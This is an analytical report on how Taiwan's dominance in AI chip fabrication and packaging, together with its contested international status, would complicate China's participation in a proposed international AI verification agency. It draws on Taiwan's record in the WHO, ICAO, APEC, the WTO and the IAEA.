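# Taiwan's status as a constraint on Chinese participation in an international AI agency

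## Why would an international AI agency have to deal with Taiwan?

An international AI agency is a proposed intergovernmental body that would set rules for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and check that its parties follow them. No such agency with inspection powers exists. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Vienna organisation whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. An AI agency would set limits, for instance on the computing power a party may use to train one model. It would use declarations, monitoring and site visits to verify compliance, and report breaches to its members, who would decide how to respond.

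Verification is the hard part of an international AI agency's work. Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium, but a trained AI model is a file that anyone who holds it can quickly copy and send abroad, and the methods behind it are ideas. The hardware is easier to track because it consists of physical objects made in factories. Training and running large models takes AI chips, which are processors specialised for doing enormous amounts of arithmetic in parallel. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), a leading AI project needs tens to hundreds of thousands of them. Nvidia's H100, which analysts often use as a unit of computing power, cost about $34,000 at its release in 2022, and a single AI chip at full load draws around 1,000 watts. The five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by the end of 2025, a large but finite number to track.

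The record of US export controls suggests that it might not be enough for an agency to count chips only in the data centres where they end up. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of computing power into China through the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the AI computing power in the country. Even careful analysts can estimate the number of smuggled chips only to within a factor of about five. Counting chips from the factory onward would at least give the agency the total from which chips could go missing, and most AI chips are made in Taiwan.

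### How AI chips are made, and how many of them in Taiwan

An AI chip goes through three stages: design, fabrication and packaging. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design their chips but leave most of the manufacturing to foundries, companies that make chips to other companies' designs. The largest foundry is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC).

In fabrication, the foundry prints circuits onto a disc of silicon called a wafer. A wafer about the size of a dinner plate holds about 60 of Nvidia's large AI chips. Making the most advanced chips requires extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. The industry labels each generation of the process in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer generations. Most of the AI chips now in use come from the 5- to 3-nanometre generations.

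Packaging then joins the processor to stacks of fast memory, which come mostly from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. This stage is a useful place to count AI chips. Epoch AI found that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips took over 90 percent of the capacity for the main type of advanced packaging, but only about 12 percent of the world's advanced processor output. Most of that output goes into phones, computers and other products that an AI agency would have no reason to track.

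Taiwan is often said to make "over 90 percent" of the most advanced chips. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026) still puts Taiwan's share of the most advanced logic chips (processors, as opposed to memory) at about 90 percent, but gives no source. The figure needs some care because it has circulated since before TSMC made any chips in Arizona.

Taiwan's share of the world's advanced chipmaking capacity depends on how "advanced" is defined. The market research firm TrendForce sets the threshold at the 16/14-nanometre generation, which is more than a decade old. By that definition, its *Foundry Capacity Market Share of Advanced Process to Decline in Taiwan, Korea* (2024) gave Taiwan 66 percent of world capacity, South Korea 11, the United States 10 and China 9. Van Gerven's *Taiwan continues to dominate the leading edge* reported slightly earlier TrendForce figures, which gave Taiwan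 68 percent by the same definition and 80 percent for processes that use EUV machines. The 80 percent figure is more relevant here because current generations of AI chips are made with EUV processes.

Many figures also cause confusion because they describe TSMC rather than Taiwan. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) puts the company's share of foundry revenue at 72.5 percent in the second quarter of 2026, but this covers chips of every kind and plants in every country. Mint's *‘No more wafers’*, a news report on the company's expansion in Arizona, says TSMC makes more than 90 percent of leading-edge chips, again without giving a source. Samsung and Intel make the rest, and TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that both had 2-nanometre products on the market in the first quarter of the year, ahead of TSMC.

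Estimating Taiwan's share of leading-edge chips from TSMC's share requires subtracting what TSMC makes abroad. The best available estimate comes from Handel Jones, who runs the consultancy International Business Strategies. His figures appeared in the *New York Times* and then in UDN's *川普親赴台積電動土典禮！紐時揭為何美企仍難擺脫對台灣依賴*, a Taiwanese news report. Jones estimates that TSMC's Arizona site produces 30,000 wafers a month, compared with 250,000 to 300,000 a month on advanced processes in Taiwan. Arizona therefore accounts for roughly a tenth of TSMC's advanced output. If TSMC makes at least nine-tenths of the world's leading-edge chips, and Taiwan makes about nine-tenths of TSMC's, then Taiwan's share of leading-edge fabrication in 2026 is between 80 and 90 percent. This is rough arithmetic based on one consultant's estimate and one unsourced newspaper figure, but it suggests that "over 90 percent"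 is now a little too high for Taiwan, though still about right for TSMC.

The world depends on Taiwan for AI chips even more than the fabrication figures imply, because of packaging. TSMC does almost all of the world's advanced chip packaging, according to CNA's *紐時：美國依賴台積電更甚以往 先進封裝成AI競爭關鍵* (2026), and UDN adds that every chip TSMC makes in Arizona, including Nvidia's processors, is still flown to Taiwan for this step. The main exception is Huawei's Ascend chips, which made up about 6 percent of the AI chips sold in 2025 by Epoch AI's count. They come from a separate manufacturing chain that Huawei turned to after US controls cut it off from TSMC. An agency that monitored only Taiwan would therefore cover most of the world's AI chip supply but little of what China makes for itself.

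Plants being built elsewhere will lower Taiwan's share of advanced chipmaking capacity, but forecasts of when have changed. In 2024, TrendForce expected the share to fall to 55 percent by 2027. By December 2025, the firm expected it to reach about that level by 2030, according to SemiMedia's *Global chip capacity shifts as U.S. advanced node share seen reaching 28%* (2025).

### One China seat, two governments

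Beijing's claim to Taiwan is decades older than the AI industry, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* argues that Beijing's interest in unification does not depend on any economic benefit the island could bring. But Taiwan's chips make the dispute an obstacle to an international AI treaty.

The dispute goes back to a civil war that never formally ended. China's Qing dynasty ceded Taiwan to Japan in 1895. When Japan surrendered in 1945, the Republic of China (ROC), which then governed the mainland, took over the island's administration. The ROC also signed the United Nations Charter that year and took China's permanent seat on the Security Council. In 1949 the Chinese Communist Party won the war on the mainland and proclaimed the People's Republic of China (PRC) in Beijing, and the ROC government under Chiang Kai-shek withdrew to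 Taipei. Each government claimed to be the only lawful government of all China. The ROC still governs Taiwan, which the PRC has never governed.

The government in Taipei held China's seat at the UN for 22 years, until the General Assembly adopted Resolution 2758 on 25 October 1971 by 76 votes to 35, with 17 abstentions. Thant (1971) informed the Security Council of the result in *Letter dated 26 October 1971 from the Secretary-General*. The resolution restores to the PRC "all its rights", recognises its representatives as the only legitimate representatives of China to the UN, and expels "the representatives of Chiang Kai-Shek" from the UN and "all the organizations related to it". It does not mention Taiwan or the Republic of China by name, and it does not address who holds sovereignty over the island or whether its people might take part in international bodies in some other capacity.

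Beijing holds that the resolution settled both Taiwan's status and its representation at the UN. *China's Position Paper on the United Nations General Assembly Resolution 2758* (2025), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, argues that in 1949 a new government replaced an old one within the same state. Because the state's borders did not change, the paper says, sovereignty over Taiwan passed to the PRC along with everything else. It adds that the UN accepts representatives only from sovereign states, so Taiwan, as part of China, has no right to send its own. The paper also argues that the resolution was right not to use the name "Republic of China" for the representatives it expelled, because the "Republic of China" had no authority to act for China after 1949.

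The ministry's best evidence is probably the drafting history. The United States had backed a rival proposal to admit the PRC and keep the ROC, but the Assembly passed Resolution 2758 first and never voted on the rival. Member states therefore had a version of "two Chinas" available and adopted a text that excluded it. This is good evidence that they did not want two delegations, but much weaker evidence that they meant to rule on who owns Taiwan. Beijing's conclusion depends on the first step of its argument, about what happened to sovereignty in 1949, and the resolution contains no statement about that.

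The opposing view is that the vote decided only which government should speak for China. Chen (2023) argues this in *Breaking Through the Challenges of Taiwan’s International Engagement*, adding that the General Assembly has no legal power to decide whether Taiwan is a state. Chen wants Taiwan to have a larger place in international bodies, so this is advocacy as well as legal analysis, but anyone can check the claim about what the vote decided against the text of the resolution. Some lawyers also argue that Taiwan's status is undetermined because Japan gave up the island in the 1951 peace treaty without saying to whom. Beijing calls that a falsehood and holds that Japan's defeat in 1945 settled the matter.

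Washington and Taipei both reject Beijing's reading of Resolution 2758. The US government says that Beijing misuses the resolution to keep Taiwan out of international bodies, and it supports Taiwan's "meaningful participation" in the UN system, but it takes no position on sovereignty over the island. Taiwan's present government, by contrast, holds that the ROC is already a sovereign state, that neither it nor the PRC is subordinate to the other, and that the resolution gives Beijing no right to represent Taiwan's people. In an April 2025 survey for Taiwan's Mainland Affairs Council, 80.6 percent of respondents opposed Beijing's one-China principle, according to *Taiwan*, by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises the US Congress. IPAC's *UNGA Resolution 2758 Factsheet*, from an international alliance of parliamentarians critical of Beijing, maintains that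 the resolution has no bearing on how other countries choose to deal with Taiwan.

The UN's own staff have followed a practice closer to Beijing's position. In 2007 Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon turned away Taiwan's ratification of a women's rights convention because the UN considered the island "for all purposes" part of the PRC. The United States and others objected, and Ban backed down from the wording. But two memorandums in the UN's legal yearbook for 2010 largely returned to his original position. One described Taiwan as a province of China "with no separate status" and told staff to write "Taiwan, Province of China" in official documents. The other denied that the authorities in Taipei were a government. Chen replies that such opinions do not bind the UN's member states, and cites a senior UN official who conceded in 1947 that they were not meant to affect what other UN organs do.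 Chen seems right on the law, but this may matter less in practice, since secretariats issue the invitations, register the delegates and choose the names on the documents, and Taiwan's occasional appearances at the World Health Organization and the International Civil Aviation Organization have depended on Beijing's consent.

### The principle and the policy

Beijing's one-China *principle* is often confused with Washington's similar-sounding one-China *policy*. The principle is that there is one China, that Taiwan is part of it, and that the PRC is its sole legal government. Under its policy, the United States recognises the PRC as the sole legal government of China and "acknowledges" the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China, without endorsing it. This leaves room for unofficial relations with Taipei and for arms sales to it. Many other governments have their own one-China policies,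 and the wording varies.

The number of states that side with Beijing on Taiwan depends on the test used. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says that 183 countries have diplomatic relations with Beijing "on the basis of the one-China principle". USCC counts only countries that have signed on to statements endorsing the principle, and found 119 as of January 2025. The difference includes states that recognise the PRC but have not accepted its claim to the island. That gap is narrowing, as USCC's count was only 51 in February 2023. Most members of a new agency open to all states would therefore have endorsed the one-China principle, but the United States, whose companies design most of the chips, would not have.

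Wording of this kind has consequences outside negotiations. In 2025, Washington deleted the sentence that it "does not support Taiwan independence" from a factsheet. China held military exercises near Taiwan, which its foreign ministry presented as punishment for the deletion. The drafters of an AI agency's charter would have to decide what to call Taiwan, where most AI chips come from, and officials in Washington, Beijing and Taipei would read the result closely.

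An agency that wants to count chips where they are made would have to settle questions of membership, inspection and jurisdiction. The membership question is who may join, and whether Taiwan could take part in any form that Beijing would accept. An agency inside the UN system would start from Resolution 2758 and the Secretariat's interpretation of it. An agency founded by a separate treaty could write its own rules, but it would still need Beijing's signature if it wanted China as a party. The inspection question is who may enter TSMC's plants and at whose invitation, because Taipei controls access to them while Beijing claims the sole right to speak for Taiwan. The jurisdiction question is whose law applies once inspectors are inside, including who protects them, who guards the company's trade secrets, and which government answers for a breach. These questions can be answered differently.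 The IAEA, for example, has inspected nuclear facilities in Taiwan for decades, although Taiwan is not a member.

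## On what terms has Beijing accepted or refused Taiwan in other international bodies?

Beijing has faced the question of Taiwan's participation in international bodies many times since 1971, and has sometimes accepted it. Taiwan is a full member of the World Trade Organization (WTO), the Asian Development Bank and the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). It has almost no part in the UN system, where Beijing presses organisations and their member states to keep it out, according to Bokša, Buschmann and colleagues (2025) in *Next-Generation Perspectives on Taiwan*. The cases also differ in who had to agree to Taiwan's presence and whether anyone could later withdraw that agreement.

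### The World Health Organization

The ROC was a founding member of the World Health Organization (WHO). In May 1972, seven months after Resolution 2758, the World Health Assembly, the WHO's yearly meeting of member states, gave China's seat to the PRC in a resolution with nearly the same wording. In 1997, Taiwan's allies first proposed inviting it back as an observer. The United States and most of the committee handling the proposal sided with Beijing, which argued that only the Chinese government could apply on behalf of a Chinese province (Talmon 2020, *Germany supports Taiwan's participation in the WHA as an observer*). The assembly rejected similar proposals every year until 2008.

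Beijing did allow some technical contact. In May 2005, on the day the assembly rejected Taiwan for the ninth time, China's health minister Gao Qiang announced a memorandum of understanding with the WHO. He called it "a big gift to our Taiwan compatriots", although nobody had told Taipei about it in advance, according to China Daily's *Beijing okays technical cooperation between WHO and Taiwan* (2005). The memorandum allowed the WHO to invite Taiwanese health experts to technical activities and to send its own staff to Taiwan to investigate outbreaks, as Gao explained in China Daily's *Taiwan supported to participating in WHO activities* (2006). The experts were to attend as individuals, according to a spokesman for the Nationalist Party or Kuomintang (KMT), then Taiwan's main opposition party, who told the Taipei Times (2005) that he had obtained the memorandum's contents from Chinese officials.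 A year later the government in Taipei still had not seen the text, according to the Taipei Times (2006).

The memorandum is an early example of Beijing and an international body agreeing on terms for sending experts to Taiwan without involving Taipei. WHO staff would still have needed Taipei's permission to enter, because it controls the island's borders.

Taiwan's position improved after the KMT's Ma Ying-jeou became president in 2008. Ma accepted a formula under which both sides of the Taiwan Strait belong to one China, while leaving open what "China" means. In April 2009 the WHO's Director-General, Margaret Chan, invited the "Department of Health, Chinese Taipei" to observe that year's assembly (letter quoted in the Taipei Times, 30 April 2009). A WHO spokesman said that Beijing and Taipei had agreed on the name and passed their agreement to Chan (Taipei Times, 2 May 2009). The invitation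 covered one assembly, so Chan or her office had to renew it every year.

Even as an observer, Taiwan had very limited access to WHO technical briefings and other work in those years, according to the World Medical Association's *WMA Council Resolution on Observer Status for Taiwan*. *Memo says Taiwan not a party to IHR* (2011) quotes a confidential WHO memo released that year by a legislator from the Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), the KMT's main rival. The memo stated that Taiwan, "as a province of China", could not be a party to the International Health Regulations, the WHO's rules on reporting outbreaks. Ma's government had presented Taiwan's inclusion in those rules as a success that did not require Beijing's approval.

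WHO stopped inviting Taiwan to its assembly after the DPP's Tsai Ing-wen took office in May 2016. The last invitation, for that month's assembly, was made "in line with the One-China principle", a phrase absent from the passage of the 2009 letter that the Taipei Times quoted. Tsai would not endorse the principle, and no invitation came in 2017. According to the Taipei Times (2019), a WHO spokesman later said that earlier invitations had rested on a "cross-strait understanding" and that Taiwan would not be invited without one.

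In May 2026 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that Taiwan has no right to take part in the World Health Assembly without the central government's approval, and that the DPP's "separatist stance" had destroyed the political foundation for such approval (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on May 11, 2026* (2026)). A week later the assembly rejected Taiwan's participation for the tenth year in a row.

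Lawyers disagree about whether the WHO needs Beijing's consent to invite Taiwan. Talmon argues that it does. The WHO's constitution requires a government's consent before the organisation invites a national body from that government's territory, and he reasons that this must apply even more strongly to a part of the territory itself. *Taiwan and the World Health Assembly* (Chen 2020) argues that the assembly's rules and past practice let the Director-General invite Taiwan on his own authority. But Beijing had agreed to every past invitation, so the practice does not settle whether its consent is required. Talmon's argument, in turn, works only if one already treats Taiwan as part of the PRC's territory for the WHO's purposes.

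In 2020, after the United States, Germany and six other states had asked for Taiwan to be invited, the WHO's legal officer said that a Director-General invites observers only with clear support from the member states, and that their views on Taiwan diverged. This leaves the decision to the World Health Assembly, where Beijing has enough votes to prevail.

### Civil aviation

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is the UN agency that sets rules for civil aviation. Since 1971, Taiwan has attended only one ICAO assembly, in 2013, under President Ma Ying-jeou. The president of ICAO's council invited officials of the "Chinese Taipei Civil Aeronautics Administration" as his guests. Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs used the same name and status in *MFA Spokesman's Comments in Response to Taiwan's Presence at the 38th Session* (2013). Washington had wanted Taiwan to come as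 an observer. According to the Taipei Times (2013), Taiwan's foreign minister told legislators that Beijing had objected and proposed the lesser status of guest, and the council president said openly that he had issued the invitation "at the suggestion of the government of China". *Taiwan not invited to aviation meeting* (Luo, 2016) gives the Chinese side's milder but compatible account, that Taiwan attended after "an exchange of views" with the mainland.

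ICAO did not invite Taiwan to its next assembly, in 2016. ABS-CBN's *UN aviation agency snubs Taiwan amid impasse with China* reports that ICAO's communications chief attributed this to the UN's "One China" policy, which the agency follows. ICAO followed the same policy in 2013, when it invited Taiwan at Beijing's request. Beijing made no such request in 2016, after Tsai had taken office.

Taiwan's exclusion matters more at ICAO than at many other bodies because Taiwan does some of the work that ICAO coordinates. The world's airspace is divided into flight information regions, each with one authority that handles its air traffic. Taiwan's aviation authority runs the Taipei region and handled 1.64 million flights there in 2024, according to the Taipei Times (2025).

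Taiwan gets ICAO's rules second-hand. An opinion article in Nevis Pages arguing Taiwan's case cites an air cargo security policy that ICAO adopted in September 2016. Taiwan learned of it from friendly governments three years later, less than two years before the deadline, and still complied in time. The example comes from one side of the dispute, and it shows a delay that led to no accident or failed standard.

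Taiwan's loss of the means to raise a complaint may be a bigger problem. In January 2018 Beijing opened northbound traffic on M503, a flight route near the middle of the Taiwan Strait, despite an earlier agreement to consult Taipei first. Taiwan asked ICAO to mediate, but ICAO did not acknowledge the request, according to USINDOPACOM's *The PRC's Modification of Civilian Flight Routes in the Taiwan Strait* (2024), a paper by US military lawyers. In January 2024 Beijing moved the route six nautical miles closer to Taiwan, again without consultation. A Chinese spokesperson said the change would relieve congestion and that Beijing did not have to consult anyone on "internal matters". The lawyers conclude that Taiwan probably cannot use ICAO's formal dispute procedures, which are open only to member states.

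Another dispute reached ICAO's council in November 2026. In April, Mauritius and Seychelles had withdrawn permission for a plane carrying Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te, to cross airspace that they manage over the high seas. Lai blamed Chinese economic coercion, which Beijing denied. The United States asked the council to reaffirm that managing such airspace gives a state no sovereignty over it, according to The Straits Times' *US presses UN agency over Taiwan flight restrictions, China hits back*. Taiwan had no seat, so it could not bring the complaint itself. Beijing accused Washington of using Taiwan for political manipulation. As of 26 November, The Rio Times had found no published decision from the council (*UN Agency Faces US Push Over Taiwan Flight*, 2026).

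### Bodies where Taiwan has a seat

The ROC helped found the Asian Development Bank in 1966, and the PRC joined twenty years later. Beijing wanted Taiwan expelled, but other members, including the United States, refused. Beijing settled for a change of name, and the bank began to list Taiwan as "Taipei,China". Taipei, which had not agreed to the change, stayed away from the bank's annual meetings for two years, then returned in 1988 under protest.

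APEC avoids the question of statehood by calling its members "economies". The PRC, Taiwan and Hong Kong joined at the same time in 1991, after South Korea negotiated a memorandum with each of them. Taiwan takes part as "Chinese Taipei" and does not send its president to the leaders' summits. It usually sends a retired official or a business executive instead.

The WTO admits both states and "separate customs territories" that run their own external trade, such as Hong Kong. Taipei applied in 1990 to the WTO's predecessor, the GATT. In 1992 the GATT's council accepted Beijing's view that Taiwan should not enter before the PRC did. The PRC joined the WTO on 11 December 2001, and Taiwan followed on 1 January 2002 as the "Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu".

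Some international fisheries commissions admit Taiwan as a "fishing entity". Governments created this category because Taiwan has one of the world's largest fleets for tuna and other high-seas fish, and catch limits that left it out would have been much less effective. The term appears in a 1995 UN treaty on fish stocks and in practice means Taiwan. Taiwan joined the Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission as a fishing entity in 2004, under the name Chinese Taipei, and takes part in its decisions alongside the PRC. Taiwanese boats also catch a lot of tuna in the Indian Ocean, but the commission there belongs to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. Taiwan is not a member, and its officials can attend only as invited experts.

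| Body | Name used | Status | Whose consent | Revocable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian Development Bank | Taipei,China | Full member since 1966 (PRC joined in 1986) | The bank's members. Beijing accepted the seat in 1986, and Taipei protested against the name | Not by Beijing alone |
| APEC | Chinese Taipei | Full member since 1991 (joined with the PRC) | Existing members, Beijing and Taipei, through memorandums | Not by Beijing alone, but the host controls entry to its meetings |
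| WTO | Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu | Full member since January 2002 (PRC joined in December 2001) | WTO members, in the order Beijing wanted | Not by Beijing alone |
| Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission | Chinese Taipei | Member since 2004, as a fishing entity | The states that negotiated the convention, including the PRC | Not by Beijing alone |
| WHO technical meetings | Individual experts | Case by case since 2005 | Beijing, under its memorandum with the WHO | Yes, at each application |
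| World Health Assembly | Chinese Taipei | Observer, 2009–2016 | The Director-General, with Beijing's agreement | Yes, every year. Ended in 2017 |
| ICAO Assembly | Chinese Taipei Civil Aeronautics Administration | Guest, 2013 | The council president, at Beijing's suggestion | A single invitation, not repeated |

### The APEC summit in Shenzhen

China hosted APEC in 2026, with the leaders' summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November. This was a hard test of Taiwan's seat because Beijing calls Lai a separatist and refuses to talk to him, and as host it decided who could enter the country.

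China had hosted the APEC summit twice before. In 2001, with the DPP in power in Taipei, Beijing faxed Taiwan an unsigned invitation and rejected its envoy, a former vice president. Taiwan boycotted the summit. In 2014, under Ma, a senior Chinese official delivered the invitation in person. UA.News' *Taiwan protests to China over APEC summit invitation arrangements* attributes both accounts to a Taiwanese official.

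The argument over 2026 had begun by November 2025. Taiwan's foreign minister, Lin Chia-lung, said that month that Beijing had promised "equal participation" in writing when it was seeking to host, and was now adding conditions, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *China's harder stance toward Taiwan may impact 'equal participation'* (2025). The day before, his ministry had described the promise more narrowly, as covering delegates' safety and their freedom to enter and leave China, according to Swissinfo's *Taiwán pide a China garantizar su participación segura y en igualdad* (2025). Beijing could keep this narrower promise and still insist on the one-China principle.

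Observers saw "little visible friction" over Taiwan when APEC trade ministers met in Suzhou in May, according to *Signs emerge on how APEC host China could handle Taiwan's participation*, an analysis by the Singaporean broadcaster CNA. In September, however, Beijing kept Taiwan's economy minister out of a meeting on small businesses in Guangzhou. After the summit, a Taiwanese official disclosed this exclusion and said the two sides had held 17 rounds of talks on Taiwan's participation since November 2024, according to Fakti's *Taiwan reports cases of improper treatment by China during APEC meetings*. More than 400 Taiwanese delegates, from over 25 ministries and agencies, attended APEC meetings in China over the year. So although Beijing refuses to deal with Lai, it negotiated with his government about the seat at some length.

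Taipei's envoy to the summit was Stan Shih, the founder of the computer maker Acer. The invitation came by email, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan appoints Acer founder as APEC envoy, calls for written guarantees* (2026), and UA.News reports that it did not use the name "Chinese Taipei". Beijing said Shih could attend under the one-China principle and APEC's memorandums and practice, while Lai's spokeswoman said that equal participation was standard APEC practice and had nothing to do with the one-China principle. Neither side had to give way, because Taiwan's seat already existed under a name that both had accepted in 1991. Shih shook hands with Xi Jinping twice at the summit and said on his return that he had taken part on an equal footing, according to ABC Color's *Taiwán asegura que participó "en pie de igualdad" en la cumbre APEC* (2026).

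Most of the detail about Beijing's conduct comes from officials in Taipei, who had reasons both to complain and to claim success, but the main facts are not in doubt. Beijing made Taiwan's participation less comfortable and excluded one minister, but did not try to keep Taiwan out of the summit.

### What explains the difference?

UN membership rules explain part of the pattern. Taiwan has no full seat in any UN agency, and the two tuna commissions show how much the UN connection matters, because they involve much the same fish, boats and governments. But UN rules cannot explain why Taiwan attended the World Health Assembly for eight years and then stopped, since Resolution 2758 was just as binding in 2009 as in 2017.

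An economic mandate seems to help, since the development bank, APEC and the WTO all deal with money or trade, but it is not enough. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, both part of the UN system, transferred China's seat from Taiwan to the PRC in 1980. The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which Beijing founded, has no UN connection, and Taipei applied to join it in 2015, while the KMT was still in power. The bank's charter says that the member responsible for a non-sovereign applicant's foreign relations must submit or approve the application. The bank's president said in 2016 that Taiwan would have to apply through China's finance ministry, and Taipei gave up. In September 2021 the PRC and Taiwan applied within a week of each other to join the CPTPP, a Pacific trade pact open to separate customs territories, and Beijing publicly opposed Taiwan's entry.

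The party in power in Taipei best explains the invitations. Taiwan's access to the World Health Assembly and ICAO began under Ma and ended under Tsai. Hsieh notes in *What Do Trade Agreements Say About Taiwan?* that Beijing likewise tolerated Taiwan's trade agreements with Singapore and New Zealand under Ma but has opposed any such agreement under Tsai and Lai. But Taiwan took up its seats in the WTO and the Pacific tuna commission under a DPP president, Chen Shui-bian, and kept its APEC seat in 2026 under another. The governing party has had much less effect on seats already written into an organisation's rules than on access that Beijing can grant or refuse from year to year.

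Taiwan's place in these bodies seems to have depended less on which side joined first than on whether Beijing was asking to be let in. Taiwan was in the Asian Development Bank before the PRC, joined APEC alongside it, and entered the WTO just after it by prior arrangement. Beijing had applied to the bank, APEC and the GATT, so the existing members could make a place for Taiwan part of the bargain. The ROC was also an early member of the WHO and ICAO, but this did not protect it there. Beijing entered the UN agencies through the 1971 vote and did not need to offer anything in return. It also wrote much of the infrastructure bank's charter itself.

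This explanation is inferred from a handful of cases, and another is possible. Beijing accepted the three economic seats between 1986 and 2002, when China was poorer and more eager to join, and it may be less willing to make such bargains now that it has more influence. The fisheries commissions are some evidence against this, since Taiwan and the PRC both became founding members of a new one for the North Pacific in 2015. But Ma was Taiwan's president then, and fisheries are much less sensitive than advanced chips.

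The tuna and aviation cases also suggest that an AI agency's need for Taiwan's foundries might not be enough to secure Taiwan a place. In the Pacific, the need to cover Taiwan's fleet helped create a new category of member, but in the Indian Ocean and at ICAO, a comparable need has not overcome the UN's rules and Beijing's objections.

### Consent that Beijing can withdraw

Taipei's main objection to Beijing's terms is that access which depends on Beijing's permission is not really participation. When the first WHO invitation arrived in 2009, DPP lawmakers complained that Beijing could review Taiwan's attendance every year "on Beijing's whim", in the words of the Taipei Times. Lin Chia-lung, now foreign minister, said as an opposition legislator in 2013 that the ICAO invitation sent the message that anyone who wanted to invite Taiwan should go through China. The KMT government answered that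 the guest invitation was a first step and would not become a model for other organisations. It did not become a model, but Taiwan has not been back to ICAO since.

Beijing replies that Taiwan already gets what it needs. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the 79th WHA's Rejection of the Proposal* (2026) that it approved 18 Taiwanese experts for WHO technical activities over the previous year, and that Taiwan can exchange information on health emergencies with the WHO and other countries without obstruction. It calls the alleged gap in global defences against disease a politically driven lie. The ministry does not say how many experts applied, so the figure does not show how often it refuses.

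Even if the information flows as Beijing says, Taipei still objects to Beijing deciding who may attend. Neither government disputes that it does. Beijing says openly that Taiwan needs its approval, and that it withheld approval in 2026 because of the DPP's political stance. Beijing sees the power to refuse as part of what it means for Taiwan to belong to China, so it has little reason to give up that power in exchange for a better-run health or aviation system.

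## How does the IAEA inspect Taiwan when Taiwan is not a member?

IAEA inspectors work in Taiwan under two agreements that the Republic of China signed with the agency before losing China's seat there to Beijing. Neither agreement makes inspection depend on membership. Both have stayed in force for more than fifty years, during which Taipei ran and then abandoned a covert weapons programme and Beijing joined the agency.

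Taiwan has little chance of rejoining the IAEA. A candidate needs the support of the Board of Governors, the smaller group of member states that runs the agency, and then of the General Conference, where every member votes. A 2020 commentary in Defense One, though sympathetic to Taiwan's case, predicted that the Conference would refuse because many of the 125 countries in the Non-Aligned Movement side with Beijing.

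### The two agreements

The IAEA and the ROC signed the older agreement on 13 October 1969, and it appears in the IAEA's *The Text of a Safeguards Agreement* (INFCIRC/133, 1969). It covers one research reactor that Taipei was buying from Canada, along with its fuel, its heavy water and any nuclear material it produced. Taipei promised not to use any of this for military purposes, and to notify the IAEA when construction began and when deliveries arrived. Canada did not sign, but the agreement allows a supplier to report its own deliveries, which can give inspectors a second set of figures to compare with Taipei's. The agreement lapses only when the IAEA has ended safeguards on the reactor and on all the material in the main part of its list, so neither side can leave by giving notice.

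Under a 1955 cooperation agreement, the United States supplied Taiwan with nuclear equipment and material for peaceful use only, and kept the right to check that use. The trilateral safeguards agreement, INFCIRC/158, published as *The Text of a Safeguards Transfer Agreement Relating to a Bilateral Agreement* (1972), sets out how the job of checking passed to the IAEA. The IAEA, the ROC and the United States signed the agreement in Vienna on 6 December 1971, replacing one from 1964.

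Under the trilateral agreement, the IAEA keeps an inventory of everything it must watch. Taipei and Washington jointly report each transfer from the United States, normally within two weeks of its arrival, and give the composition, quantity, sender and recipient. The IAEA then has 30 days to list the item or explain that it cannot apply safeguards to it. Listing one item can bring others onto the inventory. If a listed reactor uses fuel from another country, that fuel and any plutonium the reactor makes are added to the inventory, the plutonium as soon as it is produced. A building is on the inventory for as long as it contains listed material. If the IAEA and Taipei calculate different amounts of new plutonium, the IAEA's figure is used until they agree.

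Taiwan promises no military use, and must cooperate with IAEA inspections and grant the inspectors legal immunities. The United States makes the same promise of no military use for any listed material that Taiwan sends it. It also suspends its own right to inspect in Taiwan for as long as the IAEA carries out the inspections. The IAEA undertakes to prevent military use only "so far as it is able".

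The American inspection rights are suspended but not cancelled, so they serve as a fallback. If the Board finds that Taipei has broken the agreement and has failed to correct the breach within a reasonable time, the Board can release the IAEA from its duty to inspect. The items concerned then come off the inventory, American rights over them revive, and the IAEA may give Washington the information it holds. The same happens if the Board decides that the IAEA cannot do its work for any other reason, and the wording is broad enough to include a political one.

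Any party can leave the agreement on six months' notice, although plutonium already made in Taiwan stays under safeguards until the IAEA releases it. If there is a breach, the Board can also use the penalties in the IAEA's Statute. It can suspend a member's rights, which would not affect Taiwan because it is no longer a member, or report the case to the UN Security Council, where Beijing has a veto.

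### The first inspection after the change of seat

The trilateral agreement was signed on 6 December 1971, six weeks after the General Assembly adopted Resolution 2758. Three days later, on 9 December, the IAEA's Board adopted a resolution, sponsored by Romania, that recognised the PRC as the only representative of China in the agency. The Board's resolution did not settle what would happen to the agreements with Taipei.

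Secret telegrams from Romania's embassy in Vienna record much of the argument that followed. They are second-hand, and partisan because Romania was on good terms with Beijing and wanted the inspections to stop, but they report the other side's reasoning in some detail. On 15 March 1972, the embassy said the IAEA's lawyers considered the agreements valid unless the Board decided otherwise (*Telegram from the Romanian Embassy in Vienna to Director Virgil Constantinescu*, Wilson Center Digital Archive). The IAEA had just published the trilateral agreement. The embassy believed the secretariat had delayed publication until after a Board meeting in February to avoid a debate, and would now treat silence as a lack of objection.

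By April the secretariat was preparing to send inspectors. According to a telegram of 16 April in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, the secretariat argued that nobody had released it from its duty to inspect, and that Taiwan had signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons accept IAEA safeguards. The Japanese head of its legal department added that abandoning the inspections would endanger Japan. IAEA Director General Sigvard Eklund wanted to go to Beijing to discuss the matter. The agency was willing to inspect quietly and tell Beijing all the details.

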